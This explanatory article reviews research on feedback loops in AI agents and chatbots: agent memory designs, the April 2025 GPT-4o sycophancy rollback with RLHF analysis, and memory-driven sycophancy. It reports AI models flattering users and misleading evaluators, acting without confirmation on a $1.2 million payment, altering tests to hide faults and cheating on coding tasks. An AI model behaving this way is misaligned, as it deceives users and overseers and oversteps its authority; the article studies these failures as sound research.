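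In the paper's worked example, an agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Warnings have worked best on similar tasks, so a model reads three failures and one success and writes three rules. The agent should pick up the egg before trying to heat it, heat it before putting it on the table, and go straight to the microwave instead of searching for it. The agent completes the task, stores its actions and the outcome, and discards the rules.

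The paper tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives the percentage that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Records | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
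| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
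| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine settings. An agent that stored both records and lessons did better with Gemma on ScienceWorld, at 56.3%. Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes reflections on its failures, did better with Gemma on ALFWorld, at 98.0%. Both margins, and Anti-Persistence's one-point lead over records with Llama on WebShop, are small enough to be due to chance. On average, Anti-Persistence scored 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for records and 49.0% for lessons. It used no extra model calls, because some tasks needed no guidance and some took fewer steps.

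Despite the paper's title, agents with stored lessons beat agents without memory in all nine settings, by about 8 points on average. But the lessons were usually less useful than the records they came from.

Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its records, so its lead over the other designs does not isolate the effect of discarding lessons. A separate test isolates it better by comparing the full design with a version that stored its guidance for later tasks. Discarding the guidance scored higher in all four settings, by 28.0 and 12.3 points for Llama on ALFWorld and WebShop respectively, and by 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen. This doesn't show that errors were reproducing, because stored guidance could do harm in other ways, such as by distracting the agent with advice meant for another task.

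Screening lessons before storing them gave inconsistent results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson on WebShop, a lessons-only agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

The design applies a mild form of decay, but only when the agent chooses between its options. Older results lose half their weight after about 350 attempts, while the records themselves do not decay. With Qwen on ALFWorld, the success rate was 96.0% at this setting and 88.7% without decay. Of two faster decay rates, the slower gave 87.3% and the faster 90.0%, so the benefit of slow decay may be partly noise.

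### The case for some consolidation

An agent cannot fit an ever-growing history into its input, and Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping records is not a long-term solution. They think agents will eventually need abstraction to reuse experience in new combinations. *More Memory, Worse Agents* also concedes that discarding every lesson loses the reliable ones. In its small test on 30 AppWorld tasks, agents succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones.

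*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) shows how much consolidation can preserve when space is limited. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, about 1.3 million tokens in total, with a memory that could hold at most 117,000 tokens by the end. When the model edited its notes every night, it later answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, and older facts were no harder to recall than newer ones. It answered only 14% correctly when its memory simply held the most recent messages that fitted. These notes went through far fewer revisions than those of Zhang and colleagues, and they consisted mainly of facts about users, which probably suffer less from merging than methods do. The comparison was also a weak one, because a searchable archive like that of Edogun and colleagues would have kept the older messages available without putting them all in the input.

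An agent can also keep the original records beneath its summaries. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly condenses its history but links each summary to the messages it replaced. Unused experience loses detail at each round, which is a form of decay, but the agent can follow the links back to the original text. Hippocam scored 97.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 78.4% without memory. On the LoCoMo questions about long conversations, it scored 77.6%, while the best of six rival systems scored 67.5%. Its accuracy on medical diagnosis was still improving after 300 tasks, although there it received the correct answer after each attempt. Zeng and colleagues did not test an agent that relied on records alone, so the value of the summaries remains uncertain.

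The links also help only if the agent notices that something is missing. A summary that has lost a condition, like the instruction always to use the desk lamp, gives little sign of the omission. Rebuilding lessons from the records at regular intervals would be safer than revising the previous version. This would be a form of the periodic correction against a log that Lam and colleagues proposed. Anti-Persistence takes the idea furthest by returning to the records for every task. Records also preserve the exact words of a user's instructions, which a summary can lose.

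However, mistakes in the records can pass into the notes. Zou tested this by changing details in 40% of the messages before each nightly update. Recall fell from 76% to 60%. The model left passages of *Moby-Dick* inserted into the conversations out of its notes, but it stored plausible false details as facts. Even when another message still contained the correct detail, the model answered only 40% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 75% when nothing had been changed.

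## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on user approval

The agents' feedback loops described so far run through memory and leave the model unchanged, but feedback can also change the model through training. A chatbot trained on its users' reactions can come to favour answers that users like, whether or not they are correct. This happened when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The company withdrew the update within days.

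### The release and the rollback

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become overly supportive but disingenuous. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave details of the training and testing.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and the change quickly reduced the effect. On Monday it started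 to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o in stages. It takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answers, and whether the answers follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

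The April update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen cases in which user memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. OpenAI published no test of the thumbs signal alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy that signal caused.

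Before the release, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these impressions and released the update.

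The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test of approval, even if its answers are more pleasing but no better. A similar problem occurs when agents grade their own work and a second grader makes the same mistakes as the first.

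### How approval changes a model

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan with an arithmetic mistake in its sales forecast. The model could praise the forecast or point out the mistake. If users tend to give more thumbs-ups to praise, the reward signal scores praise higher, and training makes the model more likely to give it, even in conversations that nobody has rated. People then rate the changed model's answers, and those ratings can be used in the next round of training.

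OpenAI's accounts do not describe a second round, so the incident is not evidence of drift that built up over many rounds. But the loop did close once in another way, when users in the A/B test approved of the changed model and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it to everyone.

Developers usually limit how far this kind of training can move a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which training tries to make as large as possible:

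average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, reference model)

The reference model is typically the model as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from it. To calculate it, one divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm and averages over the trained model's answers. The result is 0 if the two models are identical. A larger β makes the penalty smaller and the push towards high rewards stronger. The best possible solution is

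new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(β × reward)

Suppose the reference model praises the faulty forecast 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%, praise earns 0.5 more reward than correction, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of praise by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. This raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.41, so the trained model praises the forecast 29% of the time. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to praise it every time. *SuperHF* (2023) describes this as a collapse, in which the model puts all its probability on the one output with the highest reward.

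The penalty anchors the model only by limiting its distance from the reference model, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the forecast is correct. If praise and correction earned the same reward, the model would keep praising the mistake 20% of the time. If correction earned 0.5 more, the penalty would limit the improvement, and the model would still praise the mistake 13% of the time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this training amounts to updating a prior belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so the result is wrong if both are wrong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports an experiment by Gao and colleagues that is consistent with this. At a given distance from the reference model, adding an explicit penalty increased the measured reward but not the true reward.

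The result also depends on whether the anchor stays fixed. If developers repeat the training above but always measure distance from the original model, the share of praise remains at 29%. If each trained model becomes the reference for the next round, the share rises from 29% to 40%, then 53%, and reaches 97% after ten rounds. The penalty is the same in every round, but it applies only to that round's change, so the changes add up. OpenAI did not specify in its accounts what penalty or reference model it used.

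### When ratings favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when this training increases agreement with users' false claims. If training is weak, the change is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the share of answers in which the reference model agrees. The product p(1 − p) also measured how open the contest was between two memories, and it has a similar role here. A reference model that agrees with a mistake only 1% of the time would reach just 1.6% under the settings above. When training is strong, averages are no longer a safe guide, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase agreement even if correction scores better on average.

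To test how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an objection. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the model wrote more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Training on such rewards can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others.

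Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Someone who believes a false claim will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, whereas an independent rater may know the claim is false. The paper did not test this conjecture, but if it is right, thumbs ratings in ChatGPT would be the worst case because they always come from the person who asked.

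Human preference data gives mixed evidence on whether people prefer agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
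|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and much of that preference concerned valid claims, which a good assistant should agree with. The large figure for invalid claims comes from Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own prompts. The conjecture would predict this, although the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

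### Approval without correctness

A model can win approval by agreeing with the user, but also by making a wrong answer look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models of the time. One chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with up to three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

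Training raised approval in all three experiments, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but hardly changed how often the models were correct. The other columns show the evaluators' performance before and after training, in per cent.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
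| Questions, human ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Guessing between two possible answers gives an error rate of 50%, so an error rate of 58.5% means that the trained model's arguments did more harm than good. These arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. In the programming experiment, the reward came from two simple tests chosen to imitate how people check code, so only the other two experiments show the effect of training on human judgments.

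When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. This control suggests that the reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, but people who click a thumbs-up button may spend even less time checking an answer.

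A related weakness in human judgment is that people seem to treat processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the usual explanation is that ease and truth often go together in daily life, so people learn to infer truth from ease. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students statements that a certain city was in a certain country. The students more often judged a statement true when its colour stood out from the background.

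That finding has not held up well. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) found no effect of colour contrast in two online studies, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. The evidence is much stronger for repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that unfavourable results were missing from the literature, it found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. Fluency is the leading explanation, but repetition may also work by strengthening the links between ideas in memory.

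If fluency affects ratings of chatbots, users could rate a smoothly written answer higher than its content deserves, and a chatbot that keeps repeating a user's claim could make it seem truer. None of these psychology studies tested that. In Wen's experiment, the programs became harder to read after training, yet the student evaluators approved more of them. The students could not follow the code, so they relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Fluency can therefore explain only part of the misplaced approval.

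### Sycophancy before preference training

Training on approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through training and tested them at each stage on three benchmarks. These measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions or was too accommodating when giving personal advice.

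After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion benchmark, came from a stage after preference training that rewarded checkable answers.

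One benchmark that puts models under pressure needs particular caution. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, reports that the test varies the timing and strength of the user's objections together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The findings of Yang and colleagues don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning material came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so the small models may have picked up sycophancy from them. An internal measure of sycophancy was also higher for preferred answers than for rejected ones in all three models' data. But the study weakens the idea that sycophancy in general begins with users' ratings. GPT-4o is different because its previous version had gone through the same kinds of training and was less sycophantic. Something in the April update made it worse, and the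 thumbs signal is a plausible contributor.

### Approval inside the loop and statements outside it

A thumbs-up comes from a person, but it is not a human anchor, because the model can change the rating by changing its answer. An anchor is something the loop cannot change, such as an answer key or a written rule that an assistant should point out mistakes in a user's forecast.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that a choice between two answers cannot separate "better" from "more agreeable", and that no amount of such data will solve the problem. That seems too strong, because the annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable responses to invalid moral claims. The outcome evidently depends on who rates and what they are asked to judge. Ratings can also reveal failures that no written rule anticipated, and OpenAI reasonably notes that a thumbs-down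 usually means something went wrong.

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose also depends on outside information. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the sales forecast example, a penalty of 0.5 would bring praise back from 29% to 20%, the level of the reference model. But someone or something must recognise that the forecast is wrong before the penalty can be applied. Shapira and colleagues prove that the correction is the smallest change that prevents an increase in agreement, but they did not train a model with it.

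Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not automatically provide an anchor either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose written criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played the same values down. The criteria were human-inspired and came from outside the loop, but they still encouraged sycophancy.

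OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. The update did not change that guidance, but no release test checked whether the model followed it. The expert testers came closest, since they knew the Model Spec well and judged the model partly against it, while users in the A/B test judged whether they liked the answers.

### Promised changes and measurements in 2026

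After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. These measures would strengthen the checks outside the feedback loop. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That might discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

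A later OpenAI model was still considerably sycophantic. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of the company's smaller models. Without special instructions, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% to 79.9% of the time on three sets of two-option questions, where 50% would be neutral. Yang and colleagues found averages of 92% to 94% for finished open models on similar questions. Neither study tested GPT-4o before and after its update, so we cannot tell from these figures whether OpenAI's changes worked.

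Naveed and Fain also wrote a system prompt that told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. This instruction came from outside the feedback loop and required no retraining. When a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer, the model ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% by default. Its general knowledge was about the same with either prompt.

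In a study of 200 participants who discussed policy questions with the model, the accurate version scored lower on average than the default for both satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). A company that chose between the two on ratings would pick the less accurate one. Participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both. In a separate study of email writing, the version people used made no detectable difference to the quality of their final drafts.

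Naveed and Fain instructed two further versions to be more agreeable than the default, but these did not earn significantly higher ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. But if approval does level off, training on ratings would push a blunt model towards agreement and have little effect on one that already agrees most of the time.

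## Assistants that remember their users

An assistant can also come to favour one person's views without retraining, through the notes it keeps on that person and rereads in later conversations.

People generally want an assistant to remember them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports that users of mental health chatbots see the lack of memory between sessions as a major shortcoming, and cites a systematic review in which personalised healthcare chatbots improved satisfaction and engagement. Memory need not make answers worse. In one part of *MemTrapBench* (2026), a test of how models use memories, accuracy was 92.3% with no memories and 94.4% with harmless ones, but fell to 31.1% with misleading ones.

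### Beliefs stored without their corrections

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory makes assistants more sycophantic. They started from 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, a language model played a user who had a plausible misconception and discussed the problem with an assistant. The model under test then saw either the full conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it, and answered the original question. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

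| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

On science and medicine, the memory systems produced 2.4 to 3.4 times as much sycophancy as the full conversation. An earlier abstract of *Recalling Too Well* gave two to four times. The absolute increase was at most 2.6 percentage points. It was much larger on moral dilemmas, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. Moral questions may leave more room for the user's own values, although the dataset of dilemmas excluded controversial norms.

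Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, because a memory system may store the user's belief and leave out the assistant's explanation of why it is wrong. With Mem0, sycophancy on moral dilemmas was 43.7% when the original assistant had supported the user and almost the same, 42.1%, when it had objected. It fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, an objection lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

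Sycophancy also depends on how the prompt presents the text. In a separate comparison, models were sycophantic on 12.6% of moral dilemmas when they saw the full conversation with a minimal prompt. The rate rose to 21.4% when the same conversation appeared in the format that memory systems use, and to 27.7% when extracted notes replaced the conversation under the minimal prompt.

The same influence helps when the user is right. After conversations with a correct user, models using the memory systems fixed 38% to 43% of the science answers they had first got wrong. But models given the full conversation fixed about as many, 40%, so on these questions extracting memories increased sycophancy and did little more to help models correct their mistakes.

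Other studies had similar results, with exceptions. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), Mem0 lowered accuracy on factual judgements by 11 to 13 points in each of four comparisons with a model that had no memory. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a user's chat history. The histories were real conversations from 38 people who had talked to a chatbot for two weeks. A short profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations increased agreement by 25% and the profile did not, so a summary is not always worse than the history it is based on.

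### Preferences that spread beyond their scope

An accurate memory can still cause trouble if the agent applies it in the wrong situation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can happen. The agent can generalise too far when writing a note, so that the note covers situations the user's instruction did not. It can also generalise too far when reading the note, and act on it in situations the note does not cover. A full transcript preserves the instruction's original scope, so any misuse of a transcript happens in reading.

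They tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In the first experiment, a user asked the agent to do a small chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told it not to keep asking for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note about the user. In a new session, the same model got a high-stakes task whose details gave a reason to ask the user first. The table shows how often, in per cent, the Claude models acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios.

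| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1 | 34 | 79 |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1 | 23 | 58 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In one scenario, the agent had to apply settings that would send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs without a note. When it had a note from a user who had waived confirmation for deleting some test results, it went ahead in all ten, although it was still under standing instructions to be careful with irreversible actions. In other scenarios with no user available, the notes also made agents skip safety checks they could have run themselves.

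Model judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Narrower wording gave little protection. Agents acted unsafely 79% of the time with the narrower notes and 86% of the time with the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but it also became less careful.

In the second experiment, users shared painful news, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurt. With the resulting notes, the models judged unrelated work more leniently. Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of faulty mathematical solutions, up from 22%, and preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Every Claude model shifted towards the weaker poem. The user may want kindness about a poem, but Opus 4.7 also approved a plainly wrong probability with nine of ten such notes, compared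 with two of ten runs without a note.

Notes from users who complained about lenient feedback had the opposite effect. Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A request from one conversation became a rule for judging everything the user wrote, so the problem is wider than sycophancy.

Procedures that were correct for earlier tasks spread in the same way. Agents first updated outdated tests for software that worked, then were given a correct test that failed because a safeguard was faulty. In 82% of runs with notes from ten of the earlier repairs, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. On a public benchmark of impossible coding tasks, similar notes raised the rate of cheating from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8, but only from 18% to 19% for Fable 5.

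All the later tasks were designed to fall outside the scope of the original request, so these figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Memories can also lead models to leave out information. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a memory that described the user as vulnerable reduced the decision-critical content in all five models' answers. When the models wrote the memory themselves, only one showed this drop.

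### Irrelevant memories in tool settings

When an agent uses a tool, it fills in settings that the user may never see. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must merge a large product catalogue for a user who, according to its memory, likes to skim novels. The agent chooses a quick check of the data instead of a comprehensive one.

Their 105 scenarios combine five traits, such as impatience and thrift, with seven professional fields. In each, the agent had five or six memories from the user's private life, which either reflected the trait or were neutral. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that changed for the worse compared with a run without memories. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones.

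These are worst cases, because a language model revised the scenarios over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues moved memories to other scenarios. The excess over neutral memories then fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4.

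They also scanned 6,062 real tools from a public registry and flagged 608 (10%) as having settings that such memories could shift. In samples of 50 tools from each group, they induced drift in 42 flagged tools and 3 unflagged ones. If those rates held across the registry, about 14% of its tools would be vulnerable, though the unflagged rate rests on only three cases. In one example, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk made the model set a repository of regulated health software to public instead of private. The tests ran in isolation and changed no real systems.

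Instructing GPT-5.4 in its system prompt to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories. Irrelevant memories may cause this degradation because the model treats preferences as instructions. In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction, such as one to be impatient. Shifting that activity the other way restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

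A separate filter, which let through only memories that a small model judged relevant, removed every trait memory. This was easy because the scenarios kept private life and work strictly apart. In 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. It discarded useful facts when their relevance wasn't obvious, such as a user's commitment to Peter Singer's ethics when the task was to plan meals. Filtering this strictly loses much of the benefit of memory.

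### One-off distortions and a loop that closes

Bensal, Liang and Dabas each measured how a fixed set of memories changed a later answer. The distorted answer never went back into memory in their experiments. Such a distortion can recur whenever the assistant reads the same memory, perhaps for months, without getting worse.

Liang and colleagues let agents revise their notes over several test repairs. Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% of the faults after one repair and 99% after fifteen, while Opus 4.8 rose from 7% to 41% after ten and fell to 18% after fifteen. But all these repairs were legitimate, so the agents added experience to their notes without building on earlier errors. A feedback loop would form if an agent skipped a confirmation, heard no complaint and recorded that the user was happy with the result.

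*MemEvoBench* does close the loop, by storing each answer for the next round. It gave nine models 191 cases, each with both correct and misleading memories. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged over the models and both task types (questions and tool use).

| What enters memory after each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 75.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
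| The answer and biased user feedback | 75.4 | 84.9 | 87.8 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

These averages come from the paper's results for individual models. The paper's text gives 75.2% for the second round without feedback and 71.6% for the first round with it, but neither figure matches those results. The two versions should start at about the same level because the first round comes before any feedback, and in these averages they do.

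The rise within each row is weak evidence of drift because every round uses new questions. Two models that did the tool-use tasks without memory also went from about 78% to 89%, so the later tasks were probably harder. The difference between the rows is more informative because both use the same questions. It grows from round to round, which suggests that users who reward shortcuts make an agent less and less safe. Storing the answers alone had no such clear effect.

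Even this result does not prove that errors multiply, because each round also adds another piece of biased feedback. Repeating the test with feedback that did not depend on the agent's answers would show how much of the growth comes from the loop.

Outside evidence made unsafe answers much less common, but their rate still rose each round. On the question tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro with biased feedback gave unsafe answers 66%, 72% and 80% of the time over the three rounds. When it could search the web and correct its memories, the figures were 19%, 23% and 30%.

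### Users and chatbots that strengthen each other's beliefs

The simulated users in *MemEvoBench* had fixed preferences, but a real user can change as well as the assistant, which creates a loop between them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this with a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but at first trusts the chatbot to select that evidence impartially.

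The user starts undecided between a true and a false view. In each round she states one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth, and reports one. Each report multiplies her odds for the view it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she gets twelve more reports for the false view than for the true one, she becomes 99% sure of the false view, because her odds for it are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

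When an impartial chatbot picks a report at random, a simulated user rarely becomes convinced of the false view. A sycophantic chatbot picks, or invents, the report that best supports what the user has just said, which makes her more confident and so more likely to say it again. When the chatbot always behaved this way, half the simulated users became 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled fewer users at every level tested. This comparison isolates the effect of the feedback loop, because random errors do not follow the user's opinion.

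Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the user states the false view, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a sycophantic chatbot can report that piece. An impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence only 40% of the time. Users who knew about sycophancy also did better, but when 10% to 50% of the responses were sycophantic, they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot.

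In the model, even a user who reasons carefully can spiral, but that user has no source of information besides the assistant. A friend, a doctor or a newspaper could act as an anchor.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for mutual influence in about 390,000 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. A companion study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages.

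Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the odds of further ones by an amount that decays with each turn. A version in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted much better than one in which chatbots did not affect users. The table shows how long each kind of influence takes to halve and its average size in log-odds, where 0 means no effect and 0.69 doubles the odds.

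| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. Its earlier messages remain in its input, and it tends to stay consistent with them. Each message's influence fades within a few turns, but new delusional messages renew it, much as recalling a memory repeatedly keeps it from decaying.

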